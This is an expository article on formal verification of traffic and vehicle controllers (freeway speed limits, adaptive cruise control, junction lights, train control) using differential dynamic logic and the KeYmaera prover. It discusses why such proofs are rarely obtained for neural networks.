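# Formal verification of traffic control algorithms, and why it has rarely been applied to neural networks

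## The claim and the terms it uses

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. Researchers have applied it to controllers for cars, trains and aircraft, and have proved for some of them that a given kind of accident cannot happen as long as the vehicle moves as the model describes. Comparable proofs are much rarer for neural networks, the programs behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions this difference in a single clause.

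"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. The claim comes near the end, in section 8, which points to other communities that work on safety. The four-sentence passage praises an effort to verify the "entire" federal aircraft collision avoidance system and names traffic control algorithms as similar work. It then adds that researchers in this field have so far paid little attention to modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".

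The bibliography cites *Towards Formal Verification of Freeway Traffic Control* (Mitsch, Loos and Platzer, 2012) for the traffic control algorithms. That paper concerns a controller that keeps a car within speed limits, which a traffic centre can change while the car is moving. Two papers are cited for the aircraft system, but neither covers all of it, so "entire" is too strong. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) compares part of a system then still under development with conditions proved safe in the paper, and states that it does not analyse the complete system. *Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (Loos, Renshaw and Platzer, 2013) verifies two avoidance manoeuvres that the three researchers designed themselves. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote all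 three papers, and all three rely on versions of KeYmaera, a program for constructing and checking proofs about physical systems under software control.

### A car and a speed limit

In a cyber-physical system, software acts on physical objects and reacts to them. NIST's *cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a definition from a 2019 international standard, which says that the computational and physical parts together define the system's behavior. Another entry, NIST's *cyber-physical systems CPS*, lists traffic flow management, health care and energy supply among the application areas. A car that slows itself down for a speed limit is about the smallest example, and it is enough to explain the other terms.

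Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a sign that lowers the speed limit to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Ten times a second, a program in the car, called the *controller*, reads the distance left to the sign and makes the car either hold its speed or brake at 5 metres per second squared.

The *model* is the mathematical description of everything the proof is about. Here it contains the laws of motion (speed is the rate of change of position, and acceleration is the rate of change of speed, or x′ = v and v′ = a). It also contains the assumptions that the brakes deliver a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and that no more than a tenth of a second passes between readings.

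The *specification* is the exact statement of what has to be true. Here, it is that v ≤ 20 whenever x ≥ s, where s is the position of the sign. This limits only the car's speed from the sign onward, so a car that stops before the sign and never moves again satisfies it. A requirement that the car also reach its destination needs a separate specification and proof.

*Formal verification* then means proving that the controller, in the model, satisfies the specification from every permitted starting point. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe it as a procedure that takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. The output is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. For the car, the system is the vehicle with its controller, and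 the environment is the road and the sign. Chip designers routinely use such procedures.

Seshia and colleagues use the term more broadly than most, to include simulations that search for violations of a formal specification without proving that there are none. The three traffic and aircraft papers contain proofs, and proof is the sense relevant to the 2016 claim.

### Why tests and simulations are not proofs

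Slowing from 30 to 20 metres per second takes (30² − 20²) / (2 × 5) = 50 metres. An engineer who knows this might add a little margin and have the controller brake at the first reading of 52 metres or less. She then tests it by starting the car at every whole number of metres from 100 to 300 before the sign, and the car obeys the limit in all 201 runs.

The controller is still wrong. The car covers 3 metres between readings. If it starts a whole number of metres from the sign, the first reading at or below 52 is always 50, 51 or 52, all of which leave enough room to brake. But a car that starts 199.5 metres away gets a reading of 52.5, holds its speed, and gets its next reading at 49.5. It brakes half a metre too late and passes the sign at about 20.1 metres per second.

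Tests at half-metre intervals would have caught this mistake, but no finite list of tests covers every starting distance, and varying the initial speed adds more cases. A proof can cover them all at once. Suppose the threshold is raised to 53 metres and the car starts farther away than that. When the brakes come on, the previous reading must have been above 53 metres, or the car would have braked already. The car has travelled at most 3 metres since that reading, so it has more than the 50 metres it needs to stop.

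Simulation means running the model on a computer instead of driving the car. This lets engineers do millions of runs, but each run still follows only one case. Mitsch and colleagues complain that earlier work on automated highways tested safety only partially, mostly by simulation. Loos and colleagues accept that testing and simulation find bugs and raise confidence, but they object that aircraft move continuously through infinitely many states, so no collection of runs proves anything about all of those states.

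Simulation can include realistic detail that a proof leaves out, as Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge. A proof holds only for its model. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 metres per second squared, the same slowdown takes 83 metres. The 53-metre theorem is still true, but it no longer describes the car. Mitsch and colleagues are open about such gaps in their own model, which has no lane changes and no cars joining or leaving the freeway, and they leave curves and road conditions to future work. Someone still has to check by measurement that the real vehicle stays within the model's assumptions.

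Software usually does the proving, and two terms describe how far it can be trusted. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. A program that tested only whole-metre starting points and then declared the 52-metre controller safe would be unsound. Rounding errors can also make a verifier unsound, so Loos and colleagues compute with symbols instead of approximate decimals.

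A verifier is *complete* if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. For example, a verifier might simplify its work by assuming that the car could travel 4 metres between readings. It could then prove that a threshold of 54 metres is safe, but it would return "unknown" for 53 metres, which is also safe. More computing time would not help as long as it kept that assumption. This verifier is sound but incomplete. For safety work, incompleteness is better than unsoundness, because an incomplete verifier may fail to certify a good controller, whereas an unsound one may certify a bad one.

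### What changes with a neural network

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, arranged in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and one further constant, and in many networks applies the function ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative totals with zero. For example, a neuron with weight −1 on the distance d to the sign and the constant 53 computes max(0, 53 − d), which is zero until the car is within 53 metres of the sign and then grows as the car gets closer. An engineer could build a braking rule by hand from a neuron like this. In practice, a training algorithm sets the weights. It compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on a large body of data and changes the weights gradually to reduce the errors. The trained network may brake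 very well, but no weight in it has to correspond to the 53 metres or to any other quantity in the proof above, so that proof may have no line in the program to start from.

### The argument behind the claim

Amodei and colleagues called verification infeasible without giving reasons, in a passage that had hardly any room for them. The argument below is a reconstruction, meant to be the strongest case for their claim.

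1. Checking any property of a large network costs too much computation.
2. For many of the tasks that people give to networks, no one can write down the property to prove.
3. A vehicle has to stay safe for an unlimited time, and a check of its network does not establish that.

Therefore, formal verification of modern machine learning systems is often infeasible.

Each of the three premises, where it is true, is enough on its own to block a proof, so a particular network can be proved to drive safely only if none of them holds for it. Because the conclusion is qualified by "often", one verified network does not refute it, nor do ten if they are all small and do the same kind of job.

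The premise that verification takes too much computation is the one most likely to weaken over time, since algorithms and computers improve. Seshia and colleagues, who published a first version of their paper in July 2016, thought that a network with thousands of parameters, very few by present standards, could be hard enough to model even with its training frozen. Size can also make verification intractable in systems without neural networks. Jeannin and colleagues found that they could not feasibly verify the aircraft system directly because of the large lookup table at its core. If size is the only obstacle, the question is how large a network can be before verifying it takes too much computation.

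Faster computers don't help when nobody has written down the property to be verified. The speed limit fits into one short formula because position and speed are numbers already in the model. But Seshia and colleagues describe a module in a self-driving car that has to tell humans from other objects. Its input is an image, and nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows a person. They think it may be impossible to write specifications for some learned components.

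The third premise comes from the way a controller and a vehicle act on each other. A check of the network alone might establish that the output is "brake" for every distance below 53 metres. But the car then moves, the next reading depends on what the network did before, and this cycle has no fixed end. A proof for the first ten seconds does not cover the eleventh. In aircraft control, Loos and colleagues contrast earlier results, which covered a limited time and at most four aircraft, with their own proof, which has no limit on either. Proofs over unlimited time therefore exist for controllers that people have written by hand, but whether anyone can get them for a network is a separate question.

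Seshia and colleagues raise two further difficulties that are not among the premises. First, in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list everything in the environment that matters, let alone model how it all behaves. This is a serious obstacle, but it also applies to a hand-written controller on the same street, so it cannot explain why networks in particular are hard to verify. Second, some systems keep learning after deployment, so a proof about their current weights may not hold once those weights change. An engineer can avoid this by freezing the weights, but this gives up any benefit from later learning.

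Even if all three premises are true, they explain the absence of safety proofs only if the network itself is what must be proved safe, an assumption the clause leaves unstated. Seshia and colleagues doubt this assumption. They argue that formally specifying a learned component may be unnecessary if one can specify the whole vehicle instead, for instance by requiring a minimum distance from every object, and they expect that to be easier in most cases. Amodei and colleagues themselves mention a related idea in section 7 of their paper, which is to let a system optimise its performance only while a known conservative policy can always bring it back to a safe region. In the car, the network could control the speed while a small program monitored the distance and took over the brakes at 53 metres. If the network could only hold speed or brake, the two-line proof would cover the car, whatever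 the weights were. It is hard to do this for tasks more complicated than a straight road with one sign.

Infeasibility is not the only possible explanation for the rarity. People may also leave a proof undone because it is expensive, because nobody has asked for it, or because they built the system without a proof in mind. *Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system* reports that companies rarely design industrial systems for verification, since they design them for operational needs, and that besides the problems of scale, those who do the proofs and the engineering teams have difficulty communicating. These obstacles arose with a collision avoidance system for airliners, where the case for proof is about as strong as in any field. The same obstacles would keep proofs of neural networks rare even if all three premises were false.

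## Proving that a freeway speed limit controller is safe

Mitsch and colleagues wrote the speed limit controller themselves, as a model they could prove something about, so they did not have to fit their proof to someone else's product.

When the traffic centre lowers the limit, for instance because of roadworks or a jam, the car keeps moving while the message travels to it. The centre could therefore issue a limit that no car can obey, such as one that demands a drop from 30 to 20 metres per second within a single metre. A proof has to show both that the car brakes in time for every limit it receives and that the centre issues only limits that leave room to brake. The same model fits a car that uses a camera to read roadside signs instead of receiving limits from a traffic centre. In that case, the danger is that the camera recognises a sign too late.

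The 53-metre braking rule worked for one set of brakes, one fixed sign and a car that could not speed up. Here the car can accelerate and the limit can change any number of times. The proof uses symbols instead of fixed numbers for braking, acceleration and delay, so one theorem covers every car for which an engineer can supply those values.

### Programs that include motion

A hybrid system is a model that combines discrete control decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. Mitsch and colleagues write their model in *differential dynamic logic* (dL), a logic that Platzer published in 2008 for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. In dL, a system is a *hybrid program*, which looks like ordinary code except that one of its statements lets time pass.

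| Statement | Effect | Use on the freeway |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | gives x the value e at once | the car switches to full braking |
| `x := *` | gives x any real number | the car picks some acceleration |
| `?F` | continues if F is true, otherwise discards the run | only accelerations within the car's power count |
| `α; β` | runs α, then β | the car decides, then moves |
| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β | the centre keeps the old limit or issues a new one |
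| `α*` | repeats α any number of times, or not at all | everyone decides again and again |
| `x′ = e & F` | lets x change at rate e for any length of time while F stays true | position changes at the rate given by the speed |

Several of these statements leave open what happens next, which a programmer would normally regard as a defect. A proof about such a program has to account for every possibility, so its result holds whichever one occurs.

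The claim to be proved uses a box formula, [α]φ, which means that the condition φ holds after every run of the hybrid program α. A differential equation may stop after any length of time, as Platzer (2013) explains in *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays*, and a repetition may stop after any round, so every moment of the drive is the end of some run and the formula covers the whole drive. (A companion formula, ⟨α⟩φ, means that at least one run ends with φ true.) In the slides for their conference talk, Mitsch and colleagues summarize the method in one line: initial conditions → [model] requirements.

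### The car, the centre and the clock

Let x be the car's position, v its speed and a its acceleration. The speed limit has two parts, the place x_sl where it begins and the speed v_sl that it allows from there on. Three constants describe the equipment: the braking power b, the maximum acceleration A, and the longest possible delay ε. The model repeats one round of decisions and motion:

`(car; centre; motion)*`

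In each round the car has four options.

- `a := −b`. The car brakes fully. This option has no condition attached, so it is always available.
- `?Safe; a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)`. If the limit is still far enough ahead, the car picks any acceleration that its brakes and engine can deliver. The condition Safe, derived below, defines "far enough".
- `?(x ≥ x_sl); a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A and a ≤ (v_sl − v)/ε)`. Once inside the speed limit area, the car picks any acceleration small enough to keep it within the limit for the next ε seconds.
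- `?(v = 0); a := 0`. A stationary car may stay where it is.

The last option is necessary because cars in the model cannot reverse. If a stationary car could only brake, its speed would have to drop below zero, which is not allowed, so no time could pass in the model.

The traffic centre has two options:

`(x_sl := x_sl; v_sl := v_sl) ∪ (x_sl := *; v_sl := *; ?(v_sl ≥ 0 and Safe))`

It keeps the current limit, or it issues a new one with any position and any speed, provided that the speed is not negative and the car is still far enough away. Then everything moves:

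`t := 0; x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & (v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε)`

The variable t is a clock that starts at zero in each round. The condition t ≤ ε means that the next round of decisions comes within ε seconds.

The order of the three parts accounts for the communication delay. Because the car decides before the centre does, a new limit cannot affect the car until the next round, up to ε seconds later. That interval has to cover sensing, computation, sending the message and the response of the brakes. Mitsch and colleagues note that the car's controller may also be a human driver, in which case ε is mostly reaction time.

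This program defines a *control envelope*, the set of control actions proved safe in each state, rather than selecting a particular acceleration. Any controller may choose from that set. One carmaker could program its cars to save fuel and another to arrive early, and the proof would cover both as long as the cars kept to the options above.

### How far is far enough

In the worst case, the car has just begun to accelerate as hard as it can when the centre issues a new limit. For ε seconds it keeps accelerating, travels εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. Only then does it brake. Braking at b from a speed u down to v_sl takes (u² − v_sl²)/(2b), and with v + Aε in place of u this becomes

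`(v² − v_sl²)/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv)`

Adding the distance covered during the delay gives the safe distance:

`(v² − v_sl²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)`

The condition Safe requires the car to be at least this far from x_sl. The first term is the braking distance of a car that reacts instantly. The second is the distance added by the delay, which includes both the metres the car covers before it reacts and the extra distance it needs to brake off any speed it gained in that time. For the earlier car, with A = 0, b = 5, ε = 0.1 and a drop from 30 to 20 metres per second, the terms are 50 and 3 metres, which add up to the same 53 metres as the earlier rule.

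The condition is stricter than necessary because it reserves room for full acceleration even if the car would only coast. Suppose a car with A = 4, b = 9 and ε = 0.1 is already travelling at the new limit of 20 metres per second. Safe fails in the last 2.9 metres before the limit begins, so the car must brake fully, although coasting would do no harm. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out cars going too fast.

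### One round that covers all of them

The requirement is the same as for the single sign, with letters in place of numbers: if x ≥ x_sl, then v ≤ v_sl. It has to hold after any number of rounds.

In *Lecture Notes on Control Loops & Invariants*, Platzer (2013) works through the obvious approach of checking the requirement after zero rounds, then one, then two, and so on. After each check, a claim like the original still has to be proved for all the remaining rounds. Computer scientists call this bounded model checking, and it is a good way to find errors, but if there are none, the checking never ends.

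Mathematical induction solves this problem using an *invariant*, a condition that implies safety, is true at the start, and is preserved by every step. The condition therefore holds after any number of steps.

The requirement itself does not work as an invariant. A car that races along at 30 metres per second, one metre before a limit of 20, satisfies it, because it applies only to cars that have reached the limit. A moment later the same car violates it. A usable invariant has to record whether the car is still able to comply. Mitsch and colleagues chose this one:

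`v ≤ v_sl  or  x + (v² − v_sl²)/(2b) ≤ x_sl`

In words, either the car is already slow enough, or full braking from now on will make it slow enough in time. (The invariant also includes v ≥ 0 and v_sl ≥ 0.)

The theorem assumes that the invariant is true at the start. Proving that the invariant implies the requirement takes two lines. If the car is inside the area, so x ≥ x_sl, and the second half of the invariant holds, then (v² − v_sl²)/(2b) is at most x_sl − x. That difference is zero or less, so v is at most v_sl.

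We still have to show that each round preserves the invariant. We first take the rounds in which the centre does not change the limit, and consider each of the car's options.

When the car brakes fully, x grows at the rate v, while v²/(2b) shrinks at the same rate. Their sum stays constant, so the point where the car will have slowed to the limit stays the same. A car already within the limit stays within it, since braking only slows it further.

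When Safe permits it, the car drives with some acceleration a for some time t. This increases the left side of the invariant's distance condition by (a/b + 1)(at²/2 + vt), which is the delay term of the safe distance with a and t in place of A and ε. Since a is at most A, t is at most ε, and neither factor can be negative, the increase is no larger than the margin included in Safe.

Inside the speed limit area, the car is within the limit at the start of the round, as shown above. If it accelerates by at most (v_sl − v)/ε, it gains at most v_sl − v in ε seconds, so its speed does not exceed v_sl. A car that is standing still complies with any limit.

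The harder case is a round in which the centre issues a new limit. The car has already chosen its acceleration using the old limit, so its own tests don't establish safety under the new one. But the centre has checked Safe for the new limit, and the calculation for Safe works for every acceleration between −b and A, which includes whatever the car chose. The same condition appears in both programs because each decision maker has to allow for what the other may do during the delay.

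That completes the induction, and the length of the drive never entered into it. Mitsch and colleagues state the result as a single dL formula, with the invariant as the initial condition:

`invariant → [(car; centre; motion)*](x ≥ x_sl → v ≤ v_sl)`

They proved it with the theorem prover KeYmaera and published the proof files.

### What the formula asks of a camera

Because the safe distance is a formula, engineers can use it to answer questions outside the model. Mitsch and colleagues consider a car travelling at 60 km/h whose camera has to detect a 50 km/h speed limit sign. The car can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, the computer needs 50 milliseconds to process an image, and communication and reaction take another 50 milliseconds, so ε is 0.1 seconds.

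With hard braking at 9 metres per second squared, the formula gives a distance of 7.2 metres (the paper gives "about 8 m"). The distance grows to 26.3 metres with comfortable braking at 2 metres per second squared.

The camera in the example has a sensor as wide as its focal length, so at 26 metres the image covers a strip of road 26 metres wide. The image is 640 pixels wide, so a sign half a metre across is about 12 pixels wide. The camera comes from a study of sign detection by Deguchi and colleagues, who evaluated their detector on signs 15 to 45 pixels wide. A car with this detector and gentle brakes would therefore have to react to signs smaller than any in that evaluation.

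In their slides, Mitsch and colleagues aim for the sign to be 20 pixels wide and list three ways to achieve this. The manufacturer can fit a 102 mm lens instead of the 63 mm one, use images 1,040 pixels wide, or let the car brake at 3.4 metres per second squared, which shortens the distance to 16 metres. The slides also note that resolution trades off against processing speed. By the formula, if the larger image took an extra tenth of a second to process, the safe distance under gentle braking would rise by about 5 metres, and the sign would be back to between 16 and 17 pixels wide.

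Delay matters even more if a human is driving. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 9 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres for the same slowdown, while a car that brakes equally hard but reacts instantly needs less than 5.

A traffic centre needs the car's position for this calculation. For the other quantities it can use worst cases, such as the general speed limit or the legal minimum braking power, but this makes the safe distance longer. It also needs an upper bound on the communication delay, which, according to the slides, a wireless link may not provide.

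### Obstacles that come closer

A centre usually lowers the limit because of an incident on the road, and the incident may move towards the traffic. The tail of a jam moves slowly backwards as more cars join it, while a wrong-way driver approaches much faster. Mitsch and colleagues extend the model to include an incident that approaches at a speed v_i. The lower limit must now begin in front of the incident, or the warning comes too late, so the point where the lower limit begins has a latest position as well as an earliest one.

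Let d be the safe distance from before. A car that drives no slower than v_min needs at most d/v_min seconds to cover it, and during that time the incident comes closer by d·v_i/v_min. The gap between the car and the incident therefore has to be at least

`d · (1 + v_i/v_min)`

For a stationary incident, the factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the old one, which Mitsch and colleagues take as a sign that they have not added unnecessary slack.

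The minimum speed rules out a driver who stops, waits for the incident to arrive and then accelerates past it. It strongly affects the result. For the tail of a jam that moves backwards at 5 metres per second, a minimum speed of 20 metres per second gives a factor of 1.25, whereas a minimum speed of 1 gives a factor of 6. A centre that allowed for very slow cars would have to warn drivers a long way back.

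The wrong-way driver is the extreme case. Suppose that both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second. The aim is only for the car to stop before the impact, so that the collision happens at the wrong-way driver's speed rather than twice that. With braking at 9 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the car needs 54 metres to stop. Mitsch and colleagues then replace v_min with the car's mean speed while braking, 15 metres per second, which makes the factor 3 and the distance 163 metres.

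This number is a good estimate, although it does not strictly follow from their theorem, because a car that brakes to a standstill falls below any minimum speed the model could impose. The car takes about 3.5 seconds and 54 metres to stop, while the wrong-way driver covers 104 metres, for a total of roughly 159 metres. At that distance, a car 1.8 metres wide would be about 7 pixels across in the 640-pixel camera image. If the car's driver tried to change lanes instead of braking, 163 metres would leave 2.7 seconds. Mitsch and colleagues conclude that, with the technology of 2012, only a warning from a traffic centre or from other cars could make such a situation safe.

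The extended model also revealed a fault unrelated to collisions or speeding. The centre has to issue a limit as soon as a car is about to enter the alert area around the incident. Because cars cannot reverse, the alert condition then remains true until the car has passed the incident, so the centre issues another limit in every round. Each new limit may begin a little closer to the car than the last, because the centre allows for full acceleration and the car may have accelerated less. The driver would face a rapid series of changing limits and would have to drive abnormally.

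Mitsch and colleagues call this a Zeno effect, after the ancient paradoxes in which a finite stretch contains infinitely many steps. Each of these limits satisfies the safety conditions, and the researchers had proved the extended model safe with the fault in it. They added a variable that records whether the centre has already alerted the car, adjusted the invariant to match, and proved the same safety property for this third model.

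### What it took and what it takes for granted

The proof for the third model is the longest in the paper, with 11,758 steps that KeYmaera carried out automatically and 453 that a person entered by hand. Most of the manual steps simplified the arithmetic in one of a few similar ways, and one manual step supplied the invariant. With these steps in place, the computer completes the proof in 180 seconds, not counting the time people spent finding them.

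By software standards, this is a lot of work for very few lines, and the model they describe is simple. It has only one car and leaves out curves and lane changes. It assumes that the car knows its position and speed, that its brakes always provide a deceleration of at least b, and that no message takes longer than ε. There is at most one incident and one speed limit at a time. The car also does what the controller permits and never deliberately breaks the limit.

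Modelling only one car is one of the less serious simplifications. The centre issues a separate limit for each car, so the model is enough to show that every car can meet its own limit. It doesn't show that cars won't hit each other, which Mitsch and colleagues leave to adaptive cruise control, for which Loos, Platzer and Nistor had published a separate proof the year before. The assumption about the brakes is more serious, because on a wet road the centre's calculations can be wrong for every car at once.

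A safety proof can also succeed only because the model rules out unsafe behavior. Platzer's lecture notes on events give the example of a ping-pong ball that must stay below a height of 5. In one version of the model, the differential equation runs only while the height is at most 5, which is meant to keep the paddle from missing the ball. The safety formula is then easy to prove because the ball cannot go higher in the model. Platzer warns his students that physics is "unpleasantly non-negotiable" and that such a theorem has little to do with reality.

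The minimum speed in the freeway model is also part of the motion statement. Mitsch and colleagues state it openly and give a reason for it, so it is not a blunder like the ball's ceiling. But the analysis excludes every run in which the car drops below v_min. This excludes the driver who deliberately waits for the incident, but it also excludes the ordinary driver who has to stop in traffic on the way there, so the theorem about incidents gives that ordinary driver no guarantee.

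Two of the three, Mitsch and Platzer, later worked on checking whether a running system still fits its model. They write in *ModelPlex* that "all bets are off" if it does not.

### Why the proof was within reach

The controller is short. The car has four options and the centre has two, and the induction step could handle each option separately in a few lines of algebra. The requirement is even shorter, with only two comparisons.

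Finding the invariant was the part of the proof that required insight. In the notes on events, Platzer calls finding a suitable invariant the most critical element of a proof. KeYmaera did not find this one. It came from people who understood braking and realized they should ask whether the car could still slow to the speed limit in time.

This long limited such proofs to specialists, but that has begun to change. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, used the language model GPT-5 to write proofs for KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. GPT-5 proposes a proof and the prover runs it. If the proof fails, the prover returns the point of failure, and GPT-5 summarises the lessons from the attempt and proposes another. A wrong idea wastes time and money but does not produce a false theorem, since only a proof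 that passes the prover counts.

The researchers, including Mitsch and Platzer, tried this on five difficult problems, among them a train with air brakes and the cooling of a nuclear power plant. The prover's own automation solved none. GPT-5 solved two when given the full record of its earlier attempts, and all five when given its summaries instead. The limit was eight runs and $24 in model calls. One of the five problems had taken a human expert three days.

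In the example that Kabra and colleagues explain in detail, a forest department has to keep a predator and its prey above minimum numbers indefinitely, and can add animals only at unpredictable intervals. The equations have a balance point at which neither population changes, so the department can add animals until both populations reach it and then wait as long as necessary. GPT-5 produced a 49-line proof based on this plan, using the invariant that each population lies between its minimum and its value at the balance point. The organisers of a 2025 competition for verification tools had set a related problem with the same equations, but asked for a solution over only 3.64 units of time.

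So a person no longer has to supply the invariant. People still supplied the model and the requirement in all five cases, and GPT-5 worked on programs that people had written out, in which every quantity had a name and a physical meaning.

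## Proofs for lines of cars, junctions, trains and ramp meters

The freeway theorem covers only one car. Each new vehicle in the model adds a position, speed and acceleration, and multiplies the combinations of decisions that a proof has to cover. A proof about a whole highway therefore needs some way to avoid handling all the vehicles at once.

### From two cars to any number

In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) proved that cars on a highway never collide if each follows the same rules for keeping its distance. The theorem holds for any number of cars and lanes, but nearly all of the physics is in a proof about two cars, a leader and a follower, on a straight lane.

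Brakes differ from car to car, so the model allows a range: every car can brake at least at b and at most at B. The worst case is a leader that brakes at B with a follower that manages only b. The invariant is that the follower is behind the leader and would stop behind it even then:

`x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_ℓ + v_ℓ²/(2B)`

As long as this inequality holds, the cars cannot touch. To catch up, the follower would have to be at least as fast as the leader when it reached the leader's position. Its braking distance would then be at least as long, so the left side could not be smaller than the right.

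The leader may accelerate or brake within the limits of its engine and brakes. The follower may always brake, and may remain stopped if it has stopped. It may choose any other acceleration only if the inequality still holds with `(A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f)` added to the left side. This is the delay term from the freeway model, where A is the maximum acceleration and ε is the longest delay.

Suppose that both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with A = 4, ε = 0.1, and brakes that deliver anything from 5 to 9 metres per second squared. The follower then has to leave a gap of about 45 metres. If all brakes delivered exactly 5, it would need less than 6 metres. Nearly all of the gap is needed because the follower's brakes might be weaker than the leader's.

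The proof in KeYmaera has 15 cases, depending on whether the leader brakes, coasts or accelerates and on what the follower does. In the most dangerous case, the leader brakes as hard as possible while the follower accelerates as hard as possible. For this case, a person had to supply an intermediate formula, the safe distance with the time elapsed so far in place of ε. KeYmaera did most of the rest. Milder versions of the case follow easily, since there is more room if the leader brakes less or the follower accelerates less.

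A proof that two cars are safe does not automatically extend to a line of cars. A driver could be caught between a leader that slows down and a follower that speeds up. In a closely spaced line, each driver reacts a little later than the one in front, and in some models these delays add up until a car crashes.

Loos and colleagues number the cars and use a version of dL whose formulas can refer to "every car i". Each car's controller reads only the position and speed of the nearest car ahead, and sets only its own acceleration. To check that one car stays safely behind its leader, we can therefore delete all the other cars' decisions from the formula, because they have no direct effect on these two. The leader reacts to the car in front of it, but the two-car theorem already allows the leader any acceleration. The theorem therefore covers this pair, and since the car was chosen arbitrarily,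 the result holds for every car.

This shows that every car is safely behind the next one. Delays cannot add up along the line either, because safety is transitive. Suppose Ann follows Bob and Bob follows Cem, each at a safe distance. With weak brakes, Ann would stop short of where Bob would stop with strong brakes. With weak brakes, Bob would stop at that point or beyond it, but still short of where Cem would stop with strong brakes. So Ann is also safely behind Cem, and by induction behind every car ahead of her in the lane.

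The controller appears only in the two-car part of the proof, so an engineer who wants a different cruise control has to redo just that part.

Within a single lane, a lane change looks like a car appearing or disappearing. Disappearing does no harm, but a car may appear only if it is safely behind the car ahead and the car behind is safely behind it. While it straddles the line, it counts as being in both lanes. The model requires the gap to exist before the car merges. Letting the merging car ask the car ahead to speed up and the car behind to slow down might seem more efficient, but if two cars merge at the same time, a car between them may receive both requests at once.

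The theorem still assumes that lanes are straight, cars are points, a chosen acceleration takes effect at once, and every car gets accurate data about the car ahead within ε seconds. It also assumes that everyone obeys the rules, so if a driver cuts in with ten metres to spare, it no longer covers the people behind him.

### When a light may turn red

Also in 2011, Loos and Platzer studied a junction where two lanes cross, in *Safe Intersections*. Ensuring that the lights are never green in both directions is not enough for safety, because a light could turn red when a fast car is five metres away and cannot stop in time. The proof therefore has to restrict the light controller as well as the car, just as the freeway proof had to restrict the traffic centre.

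The light may turn from green to yellow at any time. It may turn from yellow to red only if the car on its lane has passed it or is farther away than the freeway model's safe distance for a target speed of zero. That distance is about 22 metres for a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, with A and ε as before. If the car is closer, the light stays yellow until the car has passed or slowed down enough.

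This requires the light's controller to have the car's position and speed. A timer that always keeps the light yellow long enough for the fastest car would be easier to build, but Loos and Platzer decided against it because it would hold up traffic when nobody is coming and make the proof harder.

A light may turn green only if the other one is red. The theorem is that neither car is ever in the junction while its own light is red, and that at least one light is always red. The proof needs three invariants, one for each car and one for the lights.

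The proof for one lane with one light has 4,142 nodes, or individual steps, 9 of which a person entered by hand. Adding a second lane, with its own car and light, increased the proof of the same claim about the first lane to 178,539 nodes, 443 of them entered by hand. The number of nodes grew 43-fold because KeYmaera had to work through the combinations of what both cars and both lights might do. The cruise control proof avoids this growth by removing the other cars before examining any control decisions.

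This junction is still much simpler than a real one. Each lane has a single car, and the junction is a point that a car occupies only for an instant. The model therefore allows the cross traffic a green light as soon as the first car is over the line, when a real car would still be in the middle of the junction. Loos and Platzer suggest adding a constant buffer for the size of the car or the width of the lane, but leave this to future work.

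### How a failed proof supplies a missing constraint

An earlier proof covered trains under the European Train Control System, a standard for trains that travel at up to 320 km/h. At level 3 of the standard, a computer beside the track, called the radio block controller, gives each train a *movement authority*, a stretch of track where it may move. The controller extends this stretch by radio as the line ahead clears.

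*European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) uses these authorities to reduce a proof about any number of trains to a proof about one. Two trains can be in the same place only if their authorities overlap or one of the trains has left its own. So if authorities never overlap, it is enough to prove that a single train always stays inside its authority.

A train stays within its authority only if it starts to brake early enough. It must brake once the distance to the end of its authority falls to a value called SB. Platzer and Quesel built a first model from the official specification, which does not include a minimum for SB. This model is unsafe because it allows values of SB that are too small, and the train then overruns its authority. They used the proof rules of dL to find out which values are safe.

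They started with a claim that is too strong: a train that brakes fully from anywhere before the end of its authority, e, always passes that point at no more than the permitted speed d. (If it has to stop there, d is zero.) This is false for a fast train close to e, so no proof can succeed. But the attempt is still useful. The proof rules replace the motion by its solution and simplify the result, until all that remains is a condition on the train's present position p and speed v:

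`v² − d² ≤ 2b(e − p)`

The claim is true for exactly the trains that satisfy this condition. The leftover formula therefore describes every state in which the train can still comply, and Platzer and Quesel used it as the invariant. They then added the controller and asked which values of SB preserve the invariant if the train accelerates fully for ε seconds just before it reaches the braking point. This left another formula, which requires SB to be at least the safe distance, with d as the speed limit, from the freeway model that Mitsch and colleagues published three years later. Platzer and Quesel also proved that no smaller value works. They remark that the constraint is not obvious from the model, though one can explain it in retrospect.

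Programs that search a model for unsafe runs return one bad run with specific numbers. This run shows that one value of SB is too small for one train, but it does not give a formula for the value each train needs.

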